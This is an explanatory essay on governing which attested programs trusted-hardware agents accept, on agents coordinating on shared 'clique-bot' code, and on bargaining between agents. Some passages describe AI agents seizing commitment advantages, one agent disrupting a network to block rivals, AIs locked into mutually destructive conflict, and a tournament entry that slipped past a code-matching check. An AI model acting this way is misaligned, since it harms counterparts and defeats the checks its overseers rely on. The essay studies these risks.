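Microsoft gives an example of an upgrade for its Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), software for services that several organisations govern together. The service runs on three machines. Its members approve the new version's measurement, add three machines running that version, retire the three old machines one at a time, and then remove the old measurement. Users can read data throughout, but can't change it for a few seconds whenever a different machine takes charge.

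Shade Agents run in TEEs and act through a contract, which is a program on the NEAR blockchain (a public record kept by many independent computers). The contract holds the list of approved measurements. NEAR's *Agent Contract* recommends the same sequence, in which the contract's owner approves the new measurements, gives operators time to update, such as a week, and then removes the old ones. The contract checks the list again whenever an agent calls a protected function, so an agent running a removed version loses access at its next call.

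A long overlap helps companies that are slow to update, but it also keeps a flawed old version approved for longer. When version 2.0 of the Shade Agent software came out in February 2026, Hassall (2026) warned that the previous version had "known critical vulnerabilities" and told developers to upgrade as soon as possible. If a flaw lets an operator make the old version defect without changing its measurement, the operator can keep cheating until the overlap ends.

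The old version also becomes more dangerous the longer the overlap lasts, because honest companies update and cheats don't. Suppose company 1 meets 100 other companies equally often, and ten of them exploit the flaw. While all 100 run the old version, company 1 averages 1.7 per meeting. Once 86 of the 90 honest companies have updated, four honest companies and ten cheats still run the old version, and company 1 averages −0.14 per meeting with them. It should stop accepting the old version once the remaining honest users number less than half the cheats, which here means fewer than five.

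The controller usually won't know how many cheats there are, so it has to guess at a deadline. The deadline can be generous if the flaw harms only the company running the old version, because that company's partners lose nothing by continuing to accept that version.

### A developer's signing key

The simplest list controller is a developer who signs each release with a secret key. Intel's SGX reports who signed a program as well as the program's measurement, so an agent can use a rule like this:

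```
accept the counterpart if:
    the expected developer signed its program
    and it has the expected product number
    and its version number is at least my minimum
```

An agent released today will accept next year's version without any change to its own code. The developer can use the minimum version number to exclude old releases with known flaws.

But raising the minimum can produce the one-sided case in the table. Suppose version 5 accepts version 5 or later, and version 7 accepts version 6 or later. When they meet, version 5 cooperates and version 7 defects, so the company running version 5 gets −1 and the company running version 7 gets 3. This punishes companies for updating late and rewards the others each time they meet one. To prevent it, agents would have to report their minimum and check that their counterpart's minimum doesn't exclude them.

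The larger risk is that whoever holds the one signing key can approve any program. MobileCoin, a payment network whose computers run code in TEEs, considered and rejected this kind of rule. Its *Upgrading the Enclave* explains that somebody could force the key holders to sign a malicious program that leaks users' traffic, and that any existing member could then connect that program to the network.

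MobileCoin's computers therefore refuse any peer whose measurement isn't identical to their own, which makes the network a group of clique-bots. For each update to the measured code, the operators agree on a new version, try it on a test network and choose a "flag day". On that day they block new connections, confirm that every computer holds the same records, stop all the computers, and restart them with the new version. They reopen the network once the computers have attested to one another and some test payments have gone through. This avoids overlap between versions, but the network has to close for every such update.

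Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in TEEs, at first approved code by signing key and later stopped relying on the signing key alone. Its developer, SCRT Labs, chose this method in 2020 because it made upgrades easy, according to *Migrating from MRSIGNER to MRENCLAVE sealing*. Any program that SCRT Labs signed could read the network's secret keys. Under the new system, the running version passes the secret keys only to a program whose measurement the network has approved.

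SCRT Labs must still sign the new program, so it can no longer admit a program on its own but can still block one. One forum member called the change "very incremental".

### Owners, members and notaries

A contract owner has as much power over the list as a developer with a signing key. NEAR's contract lets the owner add or remove measurements at any time, and the contract can also limit which physical processors an agent may run on. NEAR recommends that the owner be a "multisig", an account that acts only when several people sign. The list is on a blockchain, so anyone can see changes to it, though perhaps only after they take effect.

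In CCF, the members of the group decide. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023; not the Howard who wrote MIRROR) describes CCF's "constitution", a program that sets out what members can propose and how many votes each proposal needs. Members can propose adding a measurement to the list of programs that may join the service. By default, the proposal passes once more than half of the members have voted for it.

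In an example from Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal*, three members vote yes, no and yes, in that order, and the proposal takes effect as soon as the third vote arrives. The system records every signed vote in a ledger that auditors can read. Each vote is a short program, so a member can write one that approves a proposal only if the proposal's contents meet certain conditions.

If the two delivery companies were the only members, "more than half" would mean both of them, so each would have a veto. With three companies, any two could approve a program that the third objected to. A constitution can give particular members a veto, but members can vote to change the constitution, so a company that relies on a veto should check how many votes it takes to abolish it.

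The notary in AWS's guide from October 2025 accepts a measurement after *K* of its *N* authorised signers approve it, and it records who submitted each measurement. Signers still need to know that a measurement belongs to the source code they reviewed. To ensure this, Fireblocks, which builds systems for holding digital assets, compiles its programs inside a TEE. The maintainers sign the exact version of the source they want, and the TEE checks their signatures before building it. The TEE can then send the measurement straight to the notary, so nobody has to copy it by hand.

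Some systems add a compulsory wait. Phala, which rents out TEEs, uses blockchain contracts to control which measurements are approved. According to Phala's *Governance Operations*, a proposal must first collect enough signatures, such as three out of five, and then wait in a public queue, typically for 24 to 72 hours on a live system. A proposal to shorten the wait must itself go through the existing wait.

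On Secret Network, the public vote also serves as a waiting period, because voting takes time. Secret Network's *Allowlist and machine replacement* lists a voting period of seven days for an ordinary proposal and one day for an urgent one.

| System | Who can approve a new version | Notice before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | Whoever holds the key | None |
| NEAR | The contract's owner | None required |
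| MobileCoin | The operators together | Time until the flag day |
| CCF | By default, more than half of the members | None after the deciding vote |
| AWS notary | *K* of *N* signers | None required |
| Phala | A set number of signers | Typically 24 to 72 hours |
| Secret Network | Voters, plus SCRT Labs | Seven days, or one if urgent |

*TEE service governance and provisioning framework*, a proposal on Flashbots' forum, argues that no single arrangement suits every application. Some need only a public record of changes, while others should put everything to a vote. It also warns that a system is only as decentralised as its least decentralised part. For example, a vote among twenty companies offers no protection if one administrator can edit the list afterwards.

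### Public logs

A public log lets everyone see what the controller has approved. The idea is modeled on Certificate Transparency, a system of public records that exposes false website certificates. Anyone can add an entry to such a log, but nobody can alter or delete one without others being able to tell. In a 2016 dissertation, *Improving Cloud Security using Secure Enclaves*, Beekman proposed extending the system to attested services so that users could find out which services exist and what they do.

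Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services*, added a log to the system that turns web names into network addresses. The owner of a service publishes a policy stating which programs may run under the service's name. A name server running inside a TEE admits a machine only if the machine's attestation meets that policy, and it logs both the policy and the attestation. Agents can fetch the attestation along with the address. In the team's test, a browser took 41 milliseconds to send its first request with or without the extra checks, because they ran while the connection was being set up.

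The design solves a problem for the messaging app Signal, whose contact-finding service has more than 40 million users. The app contains the rules for checking that service, so changing the service's code requires updating the app too. With a public policy, the owner can change the rules in one place.

The log also makes it hard to cheat a single company. Without it, a controller could send company 1's agent a list containing a defecting program while everyone else received the correct list. With the log, all the agents see the same list, so company 1 benefits if any other company notices a problem. Auditors can also search the log for policies that still admit versions with known flaws.

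Owners can still publish a bad policy. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues treat the owner as trusted but open to audit. A company might not read the log until after its agent has lost 1, but the log still deters cheating by making detection more likely. Under the rule for forged reports, raising the chance of detection from 15 to 90 percent cuts the penalty needed to deter cheating from about 5.7 to just over 0.11.

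Zhou and Yin, in *Key Management Protocol For Decentralized Root-of-Trust*, show what can happen without a public record. They call it the "stealthy deployer attack":

1. A developer releases an honest program, and people come to trust it with private data.
2. The developer quietly gets approval for a new version that copies out the data.
3. The developer then updates the program again, removing the malicious code and with it the evidence.

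Zhou and Yin say that requiring several signatures doesn't prevent this, since outsiders still can't see the change. Their solution is to start every change of approval on a blockchain. But a log of measurements shows only that the program changed. Finding out how it changed requires the source code and a reproducible build.

### What the controller can gain

Whoever controls the list may have an interest in the outcome. Suppose company 2 controls the list that company 1 and many others use. It could then approve a program that defects, run it, and get 3 instead of 2 at each meeting.

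The other companies might put up with this for a while because they also use the list to cooperate with one another. Let *x* be the share of company 1's meetings that are with the defecting program. If company 1 stays, it averages 2 − 3*x*. If it moves to a different list, it gets 0 for the *d* meetings that the move takes and then 2 per meeting, assuming its honest partners move too. With *N* meetings ahead, leaving is better if

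2(*N* − *d*) > (2 − 3*x*)*N*, or *x* > 2*d*/(3*N*).

| Meetings lost by moving, out of 300 | Share of cheating that company 1 will tolerate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% |
| 30 | 6.7% |
| 150 | 33% |

The harder it is for companies to stop using a list, the more its controller can cheat. A controller that plans to cheat therefore does best to behave well until many companies depend on its list, so a clean record isn't strong evidence that it will stay honest.

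Company 1 can protect itself better if it can reject individual programs on the shared list. Refusing a known cheat gives it 0 instead of −1, and it can still cooperate with everyone else. Its agent's report must show these rejections, because otherwise an honest program rejected by mistake would cooperate with Company 1 and lose 1. If the controller can approve programs instantly, though, it can replace each rejected cheat with another that has a new measurement.

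A controller can also profit without approving anything bad, by threatening to remove company 1's current version unless company 1 pays. If company 1 left, it would lose cooperation worth 2 in each of the *d* meetings that moving takes, so it would pay up to 2*d* to stay. If moving takes 30 meetings, the controller can demand up to 60.

Refusing to approve an update gives the controller similar power. Suppose company 1 needs a security patch worth *b* per meeting for *N* meetings. It would pay up to *bN* for approval, but never more than 2*d*, because above that price it would rather install the patch and move. A patch worth 0.1 per meeting over 300 meetings could cost company 1 up to 30. The controller could instead ask for better trading terms, or for company 1 to buy its software.

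### What votes can prevent

Requiring several signatures makes it harder for one person to approve a bad program but easier for a few people to block a good one. If a program needs *K* of *N* signatures, *K* dishonest signers can approve a bad program, and *N* − *K* + 1 can block a good one. These two numbers add up to *N* + 1, so raising one lowers the other.

The next table assumes five signers, each with a 10 percent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others.

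| Signatures needed | Chance that dishonest signers can approve a bad program | Chance that they can block a good one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring three out of five signers looks like a good compromise if both kinds of abuse are equally harmful, but this depends heavily on the signers being independent. Five employees of company 2 are effectively one signer, because the same manager can give orders to all of them.

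Secret Network had to decide who could approve a new version in an emergency. If a new version was too faulty to start, no corrected version could read the network's keys, because it would have a different measurement. *Secret Network v 1.18* explains that the validators, who run the network's computers, can then have the old version transfer the keys to a corrected one. This takes either 66 percent of the voting power or the signatures of 11 out of 25 named validators. The second route exists in case validators with more than 34 percent of the power refuse or are unable to take part, but it also lets 11 validators approve a program by themselves. SCRT Labs tried to reduce the risk of collusion by choosing a varied group.

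Voters sometimes refuse an update. In September 2023, 86.69 percent of votes on Secret Network went against a proposed upgrade to version 1.11 (Secret Network, 2023). If a company had controlled approval through a signing key, it could have released the upgrade without a vote.

Voting is weakest when the voters are also players in the game. For example, if companies 1, 2 and 3 decide by majority vote, companies 2 and 3 can approve a program that defects only against company 1. If each pair meets once, companies 2 and 3 each get 2 from playing each other and 3 from playing company 1, for a total of 5 instead of the 4 they would get by cooperating with everyone. Company 1 gets −2 instead of 4. The voting system would not stop this, because every vote is genuine and the ledger is accurate.

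Requiring everyone's approval prevents this, but it lets any company hold up an update. If each of ten companies is 95 percent likely to approve a good update in time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60 percent.

### What delays and exit periods can prevent

A delay before a new program takes effect gives company 1 time to read the code and refuse it before the first meeting. The controller then gains nothing by approving a program that cheats, provided somebody reads the code. Only one company needs to raise the alarm. If each of 20 companies has a 10 percent chance of examining an update properly, the chance that at least one does is about 88 percent. But each company may leave the work to the other 19.

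A delay before removal limits what a controller can demand. If company 1 gets notice lasting *w* meetings and starts moving at once, it loses cooperation in only *d* − *w* meetings. The most it would pay to stay falls from 2*d* to 2(*d* − *w*), and to zero if the notice lasts as long as the move. Notice doesn't help when the controller refuses to approve a new version, because nothing is being removed. For those cases, the group could approve updates automatically unless a set number of members object.

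OutLayer is a service that manages cryptographic keys for AI agents. According to its *MPC Vaults*, a customer with its own "vault" can announce that it is leaving, wait for a period chosen in advance, and then take over its keys and run without OutLayer. The period can be from one to 30 days, and the default is one day. Customers can also leave after seven days if the organisation that governs OutLayer declares that the service has ended. Changing the period doesn't affect a departure already under way.

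The customer's right to leave OutLayer can put its own users at risk, because once the customer has taken over the keys, it can empty the accounts it manages for them. The exit period is the users' only warning, so OutLayer advises them to check how long it is before depositing anything. A 24-hour period lets the customer leave quickly but gives its users only a day to withdraw their money.

### When a patch can't wait

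The delay that gives people time to notice a bad program also holds up urgent patches. Phala's waiting period applies even to removing a compromised measurement. Phala's operators can't skip the wait in an emergency, because anyone who could skip it could also make a hidden change.

Suppose the approved version has a flaw that lets its operator cheat, and the patched version has to wait three days. Company 1 has ten meetings a day. The table shows its total payoff over the three days, assuming the patch is honest and everyone could install it immediately.

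| Share of partners exploiting the flaw | Keep accepting the old version | Refuse the old version | Switch to the patch at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42 | 0 | 60 |
| 80% | −12 | 0 | 60 |

If Company 1's agent allows it to reject programs on the shared list, the company can refuse the old version immediately and limit its loss to the missed cooperation. It still has to wait for the controller to approve the patch.

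Approving the patch without a review delay is risky because a dishonest controller could call any program an urgent patch. Suppose skipping the delay means a share *y* of company 1's meetings are with a cheating program. Company 1 then gets 60 − 90*y* over the three days, compared with 60 − 90*x* if it keeps accepting the old version, where *x* is the share of partners exploiting the flaw. Skipping the delay is better than accepting the old version only if *y* is less than *x*, and better than refusing the old version only if *y* is less than two thirds.

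On Secret Network, an ordinary proposal needs half of the votes over seven days, while an urgent one needs two thirds in a single day and a larger deposit from the proposer. In August of the same year as the rejected upgrade, an urgent upgrade passed after 24 hours with 99.97 percent in favour (Secret Network, 2023). The higher threshold makes it harder for a small group to get a program approved, but it doesn't give anyone more time to read the code.

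If the latest update introduced the flaw, the companies may not need a new approval. They can go back to the previous version, which they have already reviewed, as long as the controller hasn't removed it from the list.

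## How do independent developers come to run the same program?

A list controller can move a group from one version of a program to the next only if the group already shares one. Two developers who have never spoken could each write a correct clique-bot and still get 0 when their agents meet, because they indented the code differently.

The number of possible clique-bots is unlimited. Adding a space, a comment or a blank line to one produces another, which follows the same rule but cooperates only with its own copies. A program with 20 optional blank lines has 2²⁰ versions, or slightly more than a million. Any of them would work equally well as a standard.

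Suppose two companies each pick one of *N* clique-bots independently and uniformly at random. They pick the same one with probability 1/*N*, so each company's average payoff is 2/*N* per meeting. That is 1 with two clique-bots, 0.2 with ten, and almost zero with a million.

Call two of these programs Red and Blue. The choice between them looks like this:

| | Company 2 runs Red | Company 2 runs Blue |
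|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 runs Red** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Company 1 runs Blue** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Neither company cares which program wins, and neither can gain by breaking an agreement to run one of them. They only need to agree. (It gets harder if each company has a favourite.)

### Ways of agreeing

In *Four Paths to Compatibility*, Farrell and Simcoe (2011) survey how firms get their products to work together. They note that when the firms have the same goals, the problem is mostly communication, which the firms can solve by holding a meeting or choosing one firm for the rest to follow.

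One message is enough for the two delivery companies, as it was when they had to agree on a time to install a patch. If company 1 announces that it will run Red, company 2 risks very little by believing it. If the announcement is false, company 2's copy of Red finds no match and defects, so company 2 gets at least the 0 it would have got without an agreement.

Coordination can still fail if company 1 announces Red just as company 2 announces Blue, and each then switches to the other's choice. *Coordination Through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) describes a way to coordinate without talks, which works if one party commits first and the others follow. When nobody is clearly first, the companies need a tie-break, such as running whichever program has the smaller measurement. They have to agree on the tie-break too, but there are far fewer sensible tie-breaks than clique-bots.

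Agreeing on a program pair by pair becomes impractical in a larger group. Twenty companies form 190 pairs, and if every pair chose its own program, each company would have to maintain 19 programs. A published reference program lets all 20 companies choose the same one without talking to one another. The publisher has to fix every byte by providing the source code, the build instructions and the resulting measurement. A description of the rule isn't enough, because programs that follow the same rule can still differ, as McAfee's and Howard's do.

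Companies that can't communicate may still choose the same program if one stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an option a focal point. In his best-known example, he asked people where in New York they would go to meet someone without having agreed on a place, and many chose Grand Central Station. Other places would have worked just as well, but people expected others to think of the station. For clique-bots, the focal point might be the sample code in a chip maker's manual or the default setting in a popular toolkit for building agents.

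A small difference in expectations is enough to create a focal point. Suppose there are 1,000 clique-bots, and company 1 thinks company 2 has a 1 percent chance of picking the default and is otherwise equally likely to pick any of the other 999. The default then gives company 1 a 1 percent chance of a match, while any other program gives it about 0.1 percent, so company 1 should choose the default. If company 2 reasons the same way, they match every time. But if the manual and the toolkit contain different clique-bots and both seem equally obvious, the chance of a match falls back to one in two.

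If most delivery companies buy their agents from one dominant supplier, they already run the same program without having to discuss it. A large customer can have a similar effect. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Wal-Mart, which helped settle the standard for radio-frequency identification chips by committing to one specification. This is often the fastest route to a common program, but the supplier may choose a program that suits itself, and it usually becomes the list controller as well.

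Governments can impose standards too. Farrell and Simcoe consider this fairly uncontroversial when people gain a lot from agreeing and the options are about equally good, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on. The choice between two clique-bots that differ by a blank line fits that description, although the choice of hardware and software around them may not.

Companies can also take the question to a standards body, where engineers compare proposals and a large majority has to support one. Most such bodies can't force anyone to adopt the result, but their endorsement helps each company predict what the others are likely to do. Farrell and Simcoe expect this process to produce better standards than market competition, but members who can block a proposal can also delay it for a long time. One remedy is to start before companies have committed to rival designs.

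Standards bodies also break deadlocks by leaving some details open for each firm to decide. For example, very different laptops can follow the same standard for USB cables. This doesn't work for clique-bots, because two different programs can't, in practice, have the same measurement. A standard for exact matching therefore has to specify the finished program itself.

### Can a group get stuck with a poor program?

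The program that everyone happens to agree on may not be the best one. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, Farrell and Saloner (1985) found that the benefits of sharing a standard can trap an industry in an inferior one when firms have incomplete information, but not when they have identical preferences and complete information.

To see why complete information helps, suppose that three companies run Red, which is worth 2 per meeting to each of them, and that Blue would be worth 2.3. They decide in turn whether to switch, and nobody can switch back. If companies 1 and 2 have switched, company 3 will too, because otherwise it would match nobody. If only company 1 has switched, company 3 can match either of the others, and it chooses Blue because Blue is worth more. Company 2 can foresee this, so it follows company 1. Company 1 can foresee that both will follow, so it switches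 first.

Now suppose there are two companies, and that Blue runs only on a newer processor. Each company has the processor but doesn't know whether the other does. If company 1 switches and company 2 can't follow, company 1 gets 0 from then on. Let *h* be the chance that company 2 can't follow. Switching pays on average if

2.3(1 − *h*) > 2,

which means that *h* must be below about 13 percent. If each company puts the chance at 20 percent, neither moves, and both keep getting 2 when they could have 2.3. Farrell and Saloner call this "excess inertia".

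The companies in this example can avoid getting stuck on Red by asking each other about the processor. Company 1 can also try Blue for a while and go back to Red if company 2 doesn't follow. Suppose they have 300 meetings ahead and company 1 gives company 2 ten of them to respond. If company 2 follows after those ten, company 1 ends up 67 better off than if it had kept Red. Otherwise it loses 20. With these numbers, the trial is worth making unless *h* is above about 77 percent. Software is usually much easier to switch back than a factory, so attested agents should suffer less from this kind of inertia than the industries economists usually study.

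Economists disagree about how often real markets get stuck with inferior technology. Farrell and Simcoe describe the long dispute over the QWERTY keyboard. Paul David presented it as an inferior layout that survived because everyone had learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis questioned the evidence and argued that markets usually reach the best technology if the benefits of changing exceed the costs. Farrell and Simcoe doubt that anyone can easily settle the question, because that would take something close to an experiment that randomly gave rival technologies an early lead. Spulber, in *Unlocking Technology*, argues that consumers can escape lock-in by coordinating with one another. That seems plausible for 20 delivery companies that have one another's phone numbers, but less so for thousands of developers who don't know who else uses the program.

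### How a clique grows

A standard can also spread without any agreement, if companies copy whichever programs earn the most. Suppose a share *x* of companies run Red, the rest always defect, and companies meet at random. Red then earns 2*x* on average and the defectors earn 0, so Red does better however small its share, as long as at least two companies run it.

Red's share may grow very slowly, though. In the standard model of this process, a program's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the average payoff. The average here is 2*x*², so Red's share grows at the rate 2*x*(1 − *x*). The table shows how long Red takes to reach half of the population. One period is the time in which a program that earns 0.01 more than average grows by about 1 percent.

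| Red's share at the start | Periods until it reaches half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5 |
| 1% | 51 |
| 0.1% | 502 |

Any cost of running the program makes it even harder for Red to spread from a small share. If secure hardware costs 0.1 per meeting, a company running Red earns 2*x* − 0.1, which is less than defectors earn until Red's share passes 5 percent. A small group can do better than defectors below that share if its members seek one another out. Two companies that install Red for their own regular meetings earn 1.9 at each one, however few others have it.

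Several cliques can grow at the same time while most companies still defect. If 10 percent of companies run Red, 5 percent run Blue and 85 percent defect, Red earns 0.2 and Blue earns 0.1. Both earn more than the average of 0.025, so both spread.

Once the defectors have gone, one clique can grow only if another shrinks. If Red has a share *x* and Blue has the rest, Red earns 2*x* and Blue earns 2(1 − *x*). The larger clique earns more, so it grows until it includes everyone. Cleaner code or better documentation affects the outcome only if it changes what companies earn or which program they choose at the start.

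Even a program that pays better can lose. Suppose Red has 60 percent of companies and Blue has 40 percent, but a match between two copies of Blue is worth 2.5. Red earns 1.2 on average and Blue earns 1, so Blue dies out. In general, if a match between copies of Blue is worth 2 + *b*, Blue needs a share above

2/(4 + *b*)

to grow. With *b* = 0.5, that is about 44 percent, so a program worth a quarter more per match lowers the bar by only six percentage points.

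With three cliques, a program can grow for a while and then disappear. Suppose Red has 40 percent of companies, Blue has 35 percent and Green has 25 percent. They earn 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 respectively, and the average across all companies is 0.69. Blue earns slightly more than the average, so at first it gains companies from Green. Once Green has shrunk, Blue's main remaining rival is Red, which is larger, so Blue shrinks too.

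Companies can act before this process finishes. A developer who expects Red to win has reason to install it now, and if enough developers expect the same, Red will win. Farrell and Simcoe describe firms that court early adopters and try to shape expectations for this reason. They also describe customers who put off buying anything until they know which side will win. For example, DVD adoption slowed temporarily when a rival format called DIVX was announced.

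### Why a newcomer can't bridge two cliques

A developer who finds the market divided between Red and Blue might write a third program, Bridge, that cooperates with both. Bridge isn't a copy of either program, so both defect against it.

| | Red | Blue | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **Blue** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Bridge** | −1, 3 | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

The first company to run Bridge gets −1 at every meeting. It would do better with a program that always defects, which gets 0, and better still with Red or Blue.

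Bridge doesn't become worthwhile when more companies adopt it. Let *y* be Bridge's share and *r* be Red's. Bridge earns 2 from its own copies and −1 from everyone else, or 3*y* − 1. Red earns 2 from its own copies and 3 from every copy of Bridge, or 2*r* + 3*y*. Red is therefore ahead by

1 + 2*r*,

whatever Bridge's share is. Each new copy of Bridge helps the cliques at least as much as it helps Bridge.

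The developer can stop the losses by making Bridge cooperate only with programs that would cooperate in return. But Red and Blue wouldn't, so Bridge would defect against both and become a third clique. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* gives a formal example with four programs designed to cooperate more widely. Suitable versions of all four cooperate with one another, but none achieves cooperation with a clique-bot.

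A converter solves this problem for many products, as when one piece of software reads several file formats. But a converter between Red and Blue would have its own measurement, so neither program would accept it.

A company can instead install both programs and use whichever one its partner runs. Farrell and Simcoe call this "multi-homing" and compare it to a shop that accepts several kinds of payment card. If 60 percent of companies run Red and 40 percent run Blue, a company with only Red averages 1.2 per meeting, while a company with both gets 2, minus the cost of the second program. Adding Blue is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.8 per meeting. The company has to ask its partner which program to use, but a false answer only causes a mismatch.

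### Shared templates in programming tournaments

In 2013, members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program could read its opponent's source code. Every program played one round against each of the others. Several entrants realised beforehand that they could do better by sharing code.

One entrant proposed a common opening, to which each person could add their own strategy. Each program would cooperate with any opponent whose first 117 characters matched its own and use the added strategy against everyone else. Another entrant pointed out that somebody could keep the opening and still find a way to make the program defect.

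A third entrant posted a working template and explicitly offered it as a Schelling point. The first version had bugs, so its author had to replace it. Somebody then noticed an unnecessary timing step in the template. The author agreed that it made no significant difference but left it in, because the code had already been public for a few hours.

The organiser then ruled that copying another person's code broke the limit of one entry per person. Entrants could still describe their programs to one another, but the descriptions were unreliable. One entrant said their program would cooperate with any program that cooperated with an unconditional cooperator, then submitted one that did the reverse.

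*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that the top three of 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and chose at random. The winner, which leaned towards defecting, scored 39. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, takes this as a sign of how badly the attempts to analyse code had failed. But luck played a large part in a single run. When a participant ran the same programs another 100 times, the winner averaged 34.95 and came third. The two programs ahead of it, which averaged 37.08 and 36.15, both adjusted their play to their opponents.

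The tournament provides almost no evidence of how well a clique would have done, because the rules banned copying and no program played itself. One participant had expected some clique-bots, and another had written a program that looked for a particular word in its opponent's code, but no other entrant had used that word. A shared template could have mattered a great deal. Each program scored one point more from mutual cooperation than from mutual defection, so five programs that shared a template would each have scored four points more than five that defected against one another. That is about the gap between first and fifth place in the repeated runs.

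*The Darwin Game*, a later contest held on the same forum in 2020, allowed templates. Its programs played a different game, about dividing a sum, and higher-scoring programs had more copies in the next round. Ten people agreed to use a template that recognised other programs built from it and cooperated with them. Each person could also add private code, which was supposed to stay inactive until round 90. Eight of the ten submitted the template as agreed.

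One of the other two found a flaw in how the template compared code. The template split text into lines slightly differently from Python, the language the programs were written in. By putting a rare character inside a comment, this person could include text that the template treated as separate lines of code and Python ignored. The resulting program passed as a member of the clique without being bound by its rules. *The Darwin Game* records that this program took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and was eventually the only one left. The flaw may not have decided the result, because the program also simulated its opponents and had help from two friends' programs. Comparing complete files would have exposed it, but the other eight would then have had to give up their private code.

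## What happens when the parties prefer different standard programs?

If two companies care only about running the same program, they can agree on one with a single message. Agreement is harder when one program pays company 1 more and another pays company 2 more, because the choice of standard also determines how much each company gets.

Tennenholtz's folk theorem allows many different deals, which can lead to such disputes. The file for the even deal and the file for the deal that gives the companies 0.5 and 2.5 might differ in only one number, but they have different measurements. Even if each company's rate of sending true figures must be a whole percentage, there are 133 files in which at least one company always sends true figures and neither company averages less than 0. Choosing one of the 133 hashes determines how the companies split the gains.

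Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) state the theorem more broadly in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, applying it to any payoffs the game can produce that give each player at least its minimax payoff.

### One example with two programs

Suppose each company has written a clique-bot that uses its own data format. A company saves work worth 1 per meeting if the agents use its format, and loses 1 converting its data if they use the other's. Call company 1's program A and company 2's program B. (Either company can run either program, so these aren't the agents *A* and *B* from earlier.) Cooperation is still worth 2 to each company before counting the gain or loss from the format, and both agents still defect if their programs don't match.

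| | Company 2 runs A | Company 2 runs B |
|---|---|---|
| **Company 1 runs A** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Company 1 runs B** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

There are two pure equilibria, one in which both run A and one in which both run B. Company 2 prefers the second, but if it alone stopped running A, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0.

There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each company chooses at random. If company 2 runs A with probability *q*, company 1 expects 3*q* from A and 1 − *q* from B. These are equal when *q* is 1/4. By the same reasoning, company 1 runs A with probability 3/4. Each company therefore runs its own program three times out of four, and they match with probability

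(3/4 × 1/4) + (1/4 × 3/4) = 37.5%.

The other 62.5 percent of meetings are mismatches, and each company's expected payoff is only 0.75 per meeting. That is less than the 1 a company gets when both settle on the program the other prefers.

A third program could toss a coin to choose between the two formats. Each company would get 3 half the time and 1 half the time, for an average of 2. Both agents would run the same measured code, so either one could toss the coin and send the result to the other. The code would have to refuse a second toss for the same meeting, or a company that lost could cut the connection and try again.

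The coin program has its own measurement, though, so neither A nor B will cooperate with it. The companies have to agree on the coin program before it can help them, and company 1 would still rather agree on A.

### The advantage of committing first

Suppose company 1 publishes A, which accepts only itself, and convinces company 2 that it will never run anything else. Company 2 can then get 1 by running A or 0 by running B, so it runs A. Company 1 gets 3, which is 1 more than it would get from the coin.

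Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete for this position. They point to experiments in which an agent learned to propose contracts that kept nearly all the gains for itself. They suggest that an agent might even disrupt the network to stop rivals' commitments from getting through.

Attestation helps the company that commits first, because the other company can check the commitment. Macé and colleagues note in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* that readable code might make aggressive commitments more attractive for this reason, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones. But an attestation covers only what an agent is running now. Company 1 could install B tomorrow, so it would have to give up the ability to change its program to make its commitment last.

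If both companies do this at the same time, one is stuck with A and the other with B, and both get 0 at every meeting. The 2026 research agenda of the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a similar case in which two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource before either can verify what the other has done. Faster attestation would shorten the delay between locking in a successor and verifying the other's choice, but wouldn't eliminate it.

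Both companies can lose from a standoff even if they can change their programs. Suppose they have 300 meetings ahead. Company 2 can give way now and get 300 in total. Or it can hold out for 50 meetings, and get 750 if company 1 then gives way or 250 if company 2 has to. Holding out is better if company 2 thinks the chance that company 1 will give way is above 10 percent. Company 1 can make the same calculation, so both may hold out and get nothing from those 50 meetings.

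More flexible programs don't necessarily solve this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies two AI assistants that can read each other's code and must agree on a meeting time, with the same payoffs of 3, 1 and 0. A stubborn program always insists on its owner's favourite time. A yielding program does the same unless it finds that its counterpart is stubborn, and then it gives way.

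| My program | Against a stubborn program | Against a yielding program |
|---|---|---|
| **Stubborn** | 0 | 3 |
| **Yielding** | 1 | 0 |

Two yielding programs also clash, because each gives way only to a stubborn one. If the other side submits a yielding program with probability *q*, a stubborn program earns 3*q* and a yielding one earns 1 − *q*. An owner who puts *q* above 25 percent should therefore submit the stubborn program. If both owners do, both get 0, even though each program can read the other perfectly.

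### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this advantage can push agents to commit before they have thought things through. The argument concerns agents that choose actions only by their expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse, and makes threats if it expects others to give in. Whoever commits first can therefore shape what the others do. All the agents would be better off if they learned more before committing, but each gains by committing before the rest.

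In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs separately commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution gives. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demands unacceptable, and they end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

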